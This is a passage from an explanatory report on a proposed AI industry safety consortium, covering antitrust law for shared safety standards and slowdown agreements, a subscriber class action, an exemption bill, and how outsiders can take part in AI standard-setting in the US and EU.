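5. State what is provisional. An accurate sentence would be: "A November draft, which the members have not adopted, would raise the limit from 50% to 60%." The drafts show that the limit changed, but they can't show why. To report that the members raised it to suit one company, a journalist would need further evidence, such as an email or an account from someone who took part.

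### Do leaks punish the companies that cooperate?

The companies can object that a leak hurts whoever was most open. If OpenAI tells Google and Anthropic that a safeguard failed and the story reaches the press, OpenAI gets the bad headlines. A developer that stays out of SAFA has no joint drafts or admissions that could leak. After a few such stories, members may send lawyers instead of engineers, or stop writing things down.

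This is a serious objection to leaks of what people admitted in a meeting, for the same reason that Greenspan defended closed meetings. It is much weaker against the September disclosures, which revealed that a project existed and roughly what it would do. The talks continued after those disclosures, but outsiders can't know whether the participants became more guarded in private.

Lehane compared the companies' cooperation with that of airlines, which also help one another on safety. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. Public investigators also publish their findings on accidents. The comparison therefore supports hiding who admitted a mistake, but not hiding the rules or what went wrong.

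Reporters can reduce the harm by leaving out which company confessed to what, unless that company had misled the public about it. They can also ask developers outside SAFA the same questions. A story about a 60% limit would be fairer to SAFA's members if it also gave Meta's limit, or reported that Meta had declined to disclose one.

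## Using antitrust law

A lawsuit can force OpenAI or Google to hand over emails and drafts that a reporter could get only from an insider. Antitrust law offers the most direct route to such a lawsuit because it covers agreements among competitors and lets their customers sue. But a judge who finds an agreement illegal will usually forbid it rather than order the companies to make it stricter or more open, so people who want the safety rules to survive have reason to weigh that risk before suing.

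### How a US court would judge a shared standard

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in its analysis of pacing agreements. A court would therefore ask first whether the companies had made an agreement, and then whether it harmed competition unreasonably.

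Companies can lawfully do the same thing at the same time if each decides alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They could show that the companies had stayed out, and they quoted one chief executive who seemed to think that entering a neighbour's territory would be wrong. The Supreme Court still rejected the complaint, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. A complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct alone isn't enough.

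The same reasoning would protect a developer that slowed down on its own. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, and it had an obvious reason to do so whatever its rivals did.

An older precedent supports plaintiffs. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named them all and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct proof that the distributors had spoken to one another, because each went along with the request knowing that the others had received it too. Amodei's essay was also an open invitation, and his rivals posted their approval within a day. But those posts don't commit anyone to delay a model, whereas the distributors changed their contracts.

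SAFA would remove most of this uncertainty. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sign a charter that binds them to common rules, plaintiffs can use the charter to prove that an agreement exists, and the dispute moves on to the agreement's effects.

Courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects. These include price-fixing, dividing up a market and a bare promise among competitors to produce less. With most other agreements, a court weighs the effects. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

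AI developers would probably defend their agreement by arguing that it prevents disasters, but *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) weakens that defence. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A defendant therefore can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

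Safety can still matter under the ruling, because the Court accepted that an ethical rule could be lawful if it promoted competition. A common safety test might promote competition by letting a hospital compare the risks of Claude and Gemini before buying either. Developers should expect to defend a standard by showing how it benefits buyers, and critics can ask them for evidence.

### A common test and a slowdown

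The biological-risk test from the earlier example can illustrate how the legal risk grows with what the companies promise.

| Agreement | What each company gives up | Likely treatment in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Common test method: every member asks its model the same 100 questions and publishes the score | Very little, because each decides what to do about the result | The court weighs the effects; usually lawful unless members rig the test against a rival |
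| Common release threshold: every member withholds a model that scores 50% or more until it has safeguards | The freedom to sell a model that fails | The court probably weighs the effects; much depends on who set the limit and on what evidence |
| Pacing agreement: no member releases a more capable model before 1 July | The freedom to compete on speed | A serious risk that the court condemns it outright |

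No court has ruled on a pacing agreement for AI, and a judge might hesitate to condemn such an unfamiliar arrangement without examining its effects. The companies could still lose after a full inquiry, because the engineers' case limits the defences they can raise.

Holland & Knight advises that a court would treat a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company still setting its own timetable, very differently from an agreement to slow down. Outsiders can use the same distinction when they read a draft agreement. A clause about how to measure a danger is fairly safe for the companies, but one that limits computing power, the length of training runs or the use of AI to build better AI restricts what they compete on. Emails about release dates could also turn a harmless-looking agreement on testing into evidence of a slowdown.

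### How standards bodies end up in court

A standard that looks purely technical can break the law if a competitor controls it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the standard was a model electrical code that many states and cities adopted as law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the association that wrote the code to approve its product. The steel conduit industry paid for about 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where leaders directed them by walkie-talkie and hand signals. The proposal to approve plastic conduit failed by 394 votes to 390.

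The steel companies hadn't broken the association's voting rules. Allied Tube argued that antitrust law didn't apply because companies are free to lobby a government, even for a law that hurts their rivals. It saw influencing the code as a form of lobbying, since governments routinely copied the code into law. The Supreme Court disagreed because the voters were private parties who answered to no electorate, and some had money at stake. It accepted that private standards can benefit buyers if experts judge products on their merits and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result.

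Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can ask Congress to slow AI development without breaking antitrust law, but the freedom to lobby doesn't cover a private deal to slow down in the meantime. It also wouldn't protect them if they packed a SAFA committee to keep a rival's open model from passing a test.

The standards body can also be liable. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a new company had designed a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer, who sat on the society's boiler committee, helped draft a question to the society about such devices. The committee's chairman replied on the society's letterhead, implying that the new company's device was unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device.

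The society objected that it had neither approved the letter nor gained from it. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway, because the volunteers had appeared to act with its authority and the society was best placed to prevent the abuse. A SAFA with committee members from Google or OpenAI would face the same risk whenever one of them explained how a rule applied to a competitor. Outsiders should therefore ask for the standard, SAFA's interpretations of it, and its rules on conflicts of interest.

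### Where openness lowers the legal risk

Congress gives standards bodies a reason to be open. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress extended to them in 2004, requires courts to weigh the effects of their standard-setting rather than condemn it outright. A standards body gets further protection if it notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting work on a standard. A defendant that loses an antitrust case normally owes three times the plaintiff's loss, or $30 million for $10 million of harm. A standards body that had given notice would owe $10 million plus interest and costs.

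One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice names the standards body and describes its work in general terms. The rest of the filing stays confidential, so outsiders would learn that SAFA was writing a standard but couldn't read the draft.

To qualify, an organisation must develop voluntary standards by consensus, through procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process and appeals. The definition excludes the companies that take part, so OpenAI could owe triple damages for abusing SAFA's procedures even if SAFA did not owe them.

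The companies could instead file as a research joint venture, which would protect them directly and put their names in the published notice. This would suit shared research on how to test a model, but not a pacing agreement, because the statute generally excludes promises that restrict a member's research outside the venture.

Similarly, under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no competition problem if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can access the standard on fair terms. A standard that misses one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but its effects need examining. A smaller group can reduce the risk by informing and consulting outsiders as it works.

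| Condition | US statute | EU guidelines | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open participation | Required | All affected competitors can take part | Terms of membership undecided |
| Balanced control | Required | Fair and objective allocation of votes | Three sponsors; voting rights unknown |
| Visible procedure | Required as part of openness and due process | Outsiders can follow the work at each stage | No public draft or timetable |
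| Appeals | Required | Not one of the four conditions | Undisclosed |
| Freedom not to comply | The standard must be voluntary | Required | Undecided |
| Access to the finished standard | Not a separate condition | Required, on fair terms | Unknown |

From what is known, SAFA doesn't yet meet either set of conditions, though its sponsors could fix most of the gaps in its charter. The condition that companies remain free not to comply is a problem for critics who want SAFA's rules to be binding. A compulsory standard can still be lawful, but the companies would have to show that its effects justify it.

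A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter doesn't stop private lawsuits. The department normally publishes both the request and its answer, so a request from SAFA's sponsors would put much of their design on the public record. A journalist could ask whether they have made one.

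### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies made the subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). According to the complaint, the agreement was largely made on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three developers endorsed it.

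The subscribers also rely on a July statement in which senior staff of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That pressure gives the companies a motive to coordinate, but the staff called on the government to support a global slowdown, and requests to the government are usually lawful.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument closely follows the engineers' case.

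Proving an agreement will be harder. The complaint cites public statements of approval, but it also needs facts that make a commitment plausible. The plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay, so they may struggle to show that an agreement had already delayed any model or made it worse.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the court. The plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig, 27 October 2026), and the judge did so in November, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). SpaceXAI therefore remains a defendant alongside the other three, but the refusal doesn't by itself settle whether its subscribers must arbitrate. This was the latest known ruling in early December, and no court had decided whether the companies broke the law.

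### What the lawsuit could bring to light

If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand documents and question executives under oath. They could ask for messages between Amodei and Altman around 12 September, notes of calls about release dates, and SAFA drafts relevant to whether the companies had agreed to slow down. Outsiders could not get most of this material through records requests.

The companies have several chances to keep their agreement private. The judge may dismiss the complaint before they have handed over much evidence, because the Supreme Court in *Twombly* was worried about the cost of pre-trial disclosure in weak cases. Something similar happened to a different group of ChatGPT users, who sued Microsoft over its cloud-computing deal with OpenAI. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a California federal judge refused to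 send them to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim.

Arbitration would be worse for outsiders than an open case, because hearings are usually private, each customer typically has to proceed alone, and the arbitrator may allow few demands for documents. In October, SpaceXAI lost one attempt to impose arbitration, in a separate case over automatic renewals. A judge in the same court found that Grok's sign-up page hadn't given a subscriber who joined in March 2025 reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). The ruling helps plaintiffs who saw the same page, but not necessarily those who signed up elsewhere or later.

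Documents that the plaintiffs obtain don't automatically become public. Judges usually approve a protective order that limits confidential papers to the lawyers and experts in the case. Outsiders have the best chance of seeing a document when a lawyer attaches it to an important motion. In the federal courts of the western states, a company then generally needs compelling reasons to keep it sealed. A journalist or campaign group can ask the judge to unseal a document, and should name the document and explain why the company's reasons don't justify hiding all of it.

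A settlement can also keep the evidence from the public. Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reported that, in another antitrust case, a Texas judge ordered SpaceXAI and Apple to show him their settlement privately after OpenAI demanded to see it. A judge must publicly approve a settlement for a whole class, but a settlement with only the four named plaintiffs might reveal very little.

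### The federal agencies

The FTC and the Justice Department can investigate without waiting for a customer to sue. By September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was clearly suspicious of an antitrust exemption. He compared the companies' requests to "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit.

His suspicion is unproven, and the FTC's existing investigation of several Accord signatories may not be about their cooperation. The agency also enforces consumer protection law, so it might be examining what a company told customers about safety. The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the department can bring criminal antitrust charges. As of early December, there was no known federal case against SAFA or a pacing agreement.

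Anyone can send either agency a complaint. A useful complaint would describe a specific act, such as SAFA refusing membership to a developer that meets the published criteria. The agencies can compel companies to produce documents, but the law keeps most of that material confidential. The public learns more if the agency goes to court or settles. When the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case through a court order, it must publish the proposed terms and normally allow 60 days for comments.

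### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced their antitrust exemption bill on 23 July 2026. wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) lists it as S. 5105, before the Judiciary Committee. The bill covers six kinds of risk, including biological weapons and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers agreements to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI, as well as information sharing. It would therefore protect some pacing agreements, and probably a common release threshold too. Press accounts have described it as a bill about sharing information, and a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), includes only information and assistance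 in its list of what companies could do.

A company could use the exemption only under these conditions:

- It acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce one of the listed risks, which the company would have to prove.
- It has internal controls that limit the use of shared information for other purposes.
- Before any coordinated delay, the companies sent the Justice Department's antitrust chief a written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

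The department wouldn't have to approve the delay, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop it. Even a sincere agreement could be stopped if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The bill's ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to the part on sharing information. Companies that agreed on a delay would instead have to prove that they had no other substantial purpose.

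The main problem for outsiders is that the bill would require the Justice Department to withhold the notices from the public, so a records request would fail. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully agree to delay their next models and would need to tell only the department. By contrast, a standards body that uses the cooperative research statute gets its protection partly by accepting a public notice. Congress could make the exemption conditional on the companies disclosing the parties and the length of the delay, which they could do without revealing any security weakness.

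SAFA might benefit. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists the Frontier Model Forum and "other industrial consortia" among the bodies through which companies could coordinate. Google endorsed the bill, and one of its executives praised it for letting companies work together on standards and benchmarks. Several AI safety groups also support it.

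Congress had not decided whether to pass the Senate bill by early December. In June, Representative Bob Latta had proposed a similar text for the House's annual defence bill. Under his version, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the notices would have gone to both the FTC and the Justice Department, and companies would have lost their protection if either agency decided they were acting in bad faith. The later Senate bill drops the FTC's role.

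In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Neither that report nor Bloomberg's from the same month establishes that the exemption will survive. The House has passed its defence bill, but senators failed in July to open debate on theirs, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still trying to add chip export provisions to the final text. An aide can quickly check that text for the exemption by searching for "covered artificial intelligence security risk", the term both versions of the exemption use.

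### Is an exemption needed?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors developed an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, argues for an exemption because the law is too unclear for cautious company lawyers to let researchers call their counterparts at another company. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors in late 2024. A business review letter can take months, and researchers who find a shared weakness may not have time to set up a formal venture.

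Chinese developers have been collecting answers from American models to train cheaper copies. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that the Forum's members had been careful even in discussing how to detect this, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust law. Agency guidance would help, but it wouldn't protect the companies from private plaintiffs or state law. A similar problem arose in cybersecurity, and Congress passed an exemption in 2015 even though the agencies had issued a reassuring statement the year before.

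OpenAI, however, has said that it can begin safety work without an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a special statute, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety against competition. The Chamber named none of the experts and gave no count, so its summary is useful mainly for their arguments. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share Ferguson's doubts about a waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

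The Forum already shares some threat information, and standards bodies write common tests under existing law, so clear guidance and faster review letters might be enough for these activities. A coordinated slowdown is harder to defend without a statute. Just Security gives the example of several companies that want to give the government more than 30 days to examine their models before release. Each might fear losing customers if it waited alone, but an agreement to wait together could look like an illegal limit on output.

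### When a lawsuit pushes cooperation out of sight

The subscribers based their case on a public essay and public posts. Executives who fear another lawsuit therefore have a reason to say less in public, as well as to write less down.

Secrecy also carries legal risks. Private messages about release dates would look worse to a judge than a published proposal, and an employee who reports a criminal antitrust breach to the government has some legal protection. But someone has to learn of the messages before they can be used in a case, so in the short run the companies that announce their plans are the easiest to sue, and those that say nothing may avoid a lawsuit.

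The result of the California case could also disappoint critics who want strict rules. If the subscribers win, developers may give up common thresholds as well as any plan to slow down. If the subscribers lose before pre-trial disclosure, the public will learn almost nothing about what the companies discussed. The most useful result for outsiders would be a ruling that treats agreeing on a common test differently from agreeing to slow down. A safety group can ask the judge for permission to file a brief arguing for such a ruling without joining either side.

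A new complaint would do less damage if it challenged how SAFA treats outsiders rather than its safety tests. Suppose SAFA rejects Cohere and then issues a standard that large customers require. Cohere could ask a court to order fair access to membership and testing, and to stop rivals from judging its models. It would have to show harm to competition, not only to itself. If Cohere won, SAFA could keep its biological-risk test, but its three sponsors would no longer control who could pass it.

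## Taking part in standard-setting

If Cohere won the right to join SAFA, it could still lose every vote there. Campaign groups and academics who accept a seat on a standards body face the same problem. They have a real role if they can read a draft while it can still be changed, get written answers to their objections, and vote or appeal. Without these powers, their membership mainly lets the sponsors claim public support for a text the sponsors wrote alone.

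### The American procedure

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits other organisations to write standards. It has the best-known version of an open standards procedure. ANSI (2023) defines due process as the right of anyone with a "direct and material interest" to state a position and the reasons for it, have it considered, and appeal. The main steps are these:

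- Notice. The organisation announces its project and later its draft, so outsiders learn of both in time to respond.
- Balance. It sorts the voters into interest groups, such as producers, users and the general public. For safety standards, ANSI's usual limit is one-third of the votes for any group.
- Comment. Anyone can comment on the draft for 30 to 60 days, depending on how easily they can obtain it.
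- Written replies. Each objector gets an answer with reasons.
- Consensus. The standard needs more than a simple majority but not unanimity.
- Appeal. An objector who thinks the organisation broke its procedure can challenge it.

The same features can qualify a standards body for lower antitrust damages. But Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, warns that terms such as openness and balance have no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply them differently. If SAFA's sponsors promise an open process, outsiders can usefully ask whose rules they will follow.

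The National Institute of Standards and Technology is the federal agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its information technology laboratory already has its own rules for working under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), published as *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025). The laboratory ballots interested parties rather than a standing committee, a method called a canvass.

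### One objection, from filing to decision

Suppose SAFA follows ANSI's procedure to set the rule described earlier, which delays a release if the model scores 50% or more on a biological-risk test. A university statistician wants the rule to allow for the test's wide margin of error.

1. She files a comment before the deadline. It names the clause, explains the fault and proposes new wording, under which a model passes only if the whole 95% margin lies below 50%. On a 100-question test, the model would have to score 40% or less.
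2. The committee rejects her wording because it would hold back too many harmless models. It sends her its reasons and tells her how to appeal.
3. She maintains her objection, so the committee has to send it to all the voters, along with its reply. They may now change their votes.
4. The committee has 30 members, and its rules require two-thirds of the votes cast. In the first ballot, 19 members voted for the draft and 8 against, which is 70% in favour. After reading her objection, two members switch sides. The result is now 17 to 10, or 63%, and the draft fails.
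5. The committee offers a compromise. Developers must retest any model that scores between 40% and 50%, using 1,000 new questions. Because this changes the substance of the rule, the committee opens the new text to comment.

If nobody had switched, the draft would have passed and she could have appealed, first to SAFA and then to ANSI. But an appeal covers only procedure, as LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* explains for American laser safety standards. She might win by showing that the committee never answered her, but not by showing that the threshold is dangerous. Outsiders who care about a standard's content therefore need to persuade voters before the ballot closes.

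### The committee writing Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 to write them. Once the European Commission has listed one of these "harmonised" standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

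The committee doesn't publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added others whom colleagues had described as members, and checked sources such as speakers' profiles. It found 143 people.

| Interest | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
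| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete, and the group could not confirm every name. It saw no reason to suspect bias. But consultants have more incentive than civil servants to advertise their work on LinkedIn, so the method may overstate the consultants' share.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. It accepted that most were from industry but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, the Commission instead cited a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

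Both results could be roughly right if some self-employed consultants counted as independents in the survey and as consultancies in the LinkedIn count. Outsiders can't check this because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

Counting participants also doesn't show who votes. National standards bodies vote on drafts, and a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries expressed very similar views at a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Only two of the 89 members of Britain's AI committee came from civil society. EU law guarantees a place for organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but these organisations cannot vote. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents.

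Outsiders still have some influence. The small firms' organisation leads the working group on risk management, and the trade unions' representative leads the inclusiveness group. Experts on the committee also resisted pressure, mainly from large American companies, to adopt an international standard for managing AI, objecting that it dealt with a company's processes while the Act deals with products. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line instead. The Commission later found the international standard unsuitable, partly because it treats risk as a danger to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights.

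People who can't join the committee can comment on a draft during its public enquiry. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a country with a CEN or CENELEC member can comment, even if they don't belong to their national standards body. The newsletter also reported that JTC 21 planned strict time limits for dealing with comments. A short comment with replacement wording is therefore more likely to get proper attention than a long essay on principles.

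### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have a separate code of practice. Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The Commission received 430 submissions at the start, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The Commission later reported more than 1,000 contributors, counting a person who sent one comment the same as a company whose staff met the chairs.

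Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that no other participants were present. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the group and its partners, argued that large technology companies had used their access to weaken the rules.

Because the Commission published the drafts, anyone could see what changed. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. They must work out for themselves whether their models pose other risks, including to fundamental rights.

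This change fits the complaint about privileged access but doesn't prove it. The chairs may have thought other parts of the Act deal better with discrimination. They also needed companies to sign a voluntary code, and Meta refused to. SAFA's drafters would face the same pressure, since any developer could stay out. If they hold separate meetings with developers, they could publish a note of each meeting with the next draft, so readers can compare what the companies requested with what changed.

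### Free access to standards that are part of the law

People normally have to buy a European standard to read it. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four standards that support EU rules on toys and chemicals, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

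On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned it. According to IPPT's *CJEU, 5 March 2024* (2024), the Court reasoned that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. The rule of law requires that people can read the law, so the public interest in disclosure outweighed the commercial interests the Commission had protected. CEN-CENELEC stressed in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the ruling left copyright in place. Someone who obtains a copy may therefore not be free to republish it.

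The ruling now matters for AI because the Commission has listed its first harmonised standard under the AI Act, on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that in October the Commission also proposed free online repositories for such standards and stronger duties on standards bodies to admit civil society and academics. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

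It is less clear whether the public can see drafts and minutes. The European Commission argues that a standard has no legal effect until it appears in the Official Journal, and that the ruling therefore can't apply to earlier papers. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She was investigating a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted these papers published and consultants' clients named. On 27 November she asked the Commission to be more transparent about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

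Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked the Commission directly for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission replied that it didn't hold them. Yet five officials in the responsible unit can log in to the platform where the committee keeps its papers. Corporate Europe Observatory didn't use its right to have the refusal reviewed, so the Commission never had to explain whether a document its staff can open counts as one it holds. Anyone making a similar request should raise that question.

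The ruling wouldn't apply to a SAFA standard, for two reasons. First, a developer that follows SAFA's rules gains no legal presumption that it complies with EU law, so the rules aren't part of that law. Second, the right of access covers only documents that an EU institution holds, and SAFA is a private American project.

This could change if a government gives the rules legal force. The Commission's October proposal would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions. If one of SAFA's tests became a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, outsiders would have a strong argument for free access. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post, for non-commercial use, private standards incorporated into government rules.

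### Who could represent the public in SAFA?

Austin argued in October 2026 that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and that time to build in these values is running out. She cited a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The poll shows support for outside control of the rules but leaves open who should exercise that control.

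Four options differ greatly in what they cost and in the power they give.

| Option | Guide to cost | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest seats | Fees for a few part-time members, and staff to support them | High if the members can vote and block a decision |
| Paid expert participation | The EU pays the trade unions' confederation about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards | Moderate: better objections, but no vote |
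| Citizens' panel | Britain's 2020 climate assembly, with just over 100 members, cost roughly £500,000 | Low, unless the sponsors promise to answer or adopt its advice |
| Publication of drafts | Mainly staff time to answer comments | Low alone; moderate with a duty to reply in writing |

The number of public-interest seats matters as much as the vote that comes with them. On a nine-member board that decides by a two-thirds majority, six members can outvote three public representatives. Four public representatives could block any decision by voting together. The developers shouldn't appoint these representatives, since a member who needs the companies' approval for a second term has a reason to avoid conflict with them.

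Outside groups also need money to pay experts, because standards work takes a lot of time. Natalia Giorgi of the trade unions' confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that following the standards work and consolidating her side's comments is "a full-time job". A volunteer from a small charity can't match a company that has had staff on standards committees for 20 years. The money should come from a public agency, an independent foundation, or a fixed levy that members can't withdraw after a dispute.

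Citizens' panels are groups of ordinary people, often chosen by lot, who hear evidence and then make recommendations. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists several recent ones on AI, including a civic assembly in Snohomish and the Common Ground Panels in Utah. Zhang's *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* recommends public funding to keep such assemblies independent of corporate interests. A panel can't judge whether 100 questions measure skill with a virus, but its members are as entitled as SAFA's engineers to say how long a delay people would accept to reduce the risk of an attack.

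*Standardised bias?*, an article on the EU's standards bodies, describes the same difficulty. It reports the argument that these bodies must either settle contested questions of value themselves, without much legitimacy, or seek agreement among people whose interests may be too far apart. Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, want the Commission to take charge of politically disputed digital standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* emphasises contestability, meaning that the public can challenge a company's decisions about AI.

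With a limited budget, SAFA would do best to combine voting seats, paid support for the people who hold them, and published drafts with written replies. A panel is worth its cost if the sponsors give it a specific question and commit in advance to responding to its recommendations.

### The companies' worry about speed and expertise

Developers can fairly object that open procedures are slow. A European standard takes six years on average, according to the Commission, whose October proposal is meant to cut that to four. The Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025, but it had listed only one by the start of December 2026. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a SAFA that worked at this pace would finish its tests after the models they were written for had gone out of use.

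Openness isn't the only cause of the delay, though. The dispute over the international standard that large companies favoured held up work on quality management by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that those companies welcomed the delay. In an emergency, SAFA could also adopt a rule immediately and consult afterwards. It could publish the rule the same day and let it lapse after six months unless members confirm it following public comment.

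The objection about expertise is harder to answer, because the people who understand frontier models best often work for developers. The European Commission refused to apply its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21 because those rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems. But a standards body can use people's knowledge without giving them control. Developers' engineers could draft the test and answer questions about it, and a committee could then decide whether to adopt it, with developers holding no more than a third of the votes.

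### Signs of a decorative role

Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* uses the term "participation-washing" for processes that simulate inclusion while the organisers keep full control over the result. An invited group can check for this before it accepts:

- No vote. A group without a vote can still be useful if the members must answer its objections in writing. If they don't have to, it is an audience.
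- Late papers. A group that gets a 60-page draft the night before a meeting can't consult its experts. Ten working days is a reasonable minimum.
- No reasons. If the final text ignores an objection and nobody explains why, the group can't tell whether anyone read it.
- Terms that silence participants. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else took part when they use information from meetings. One non-profit expert said of the committee's confidentiality rules, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee."

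Whatever else SAFA keeps confidential, it has no good reason to stop participants from criticising a published standard, describing their own objections or saying how they voted.

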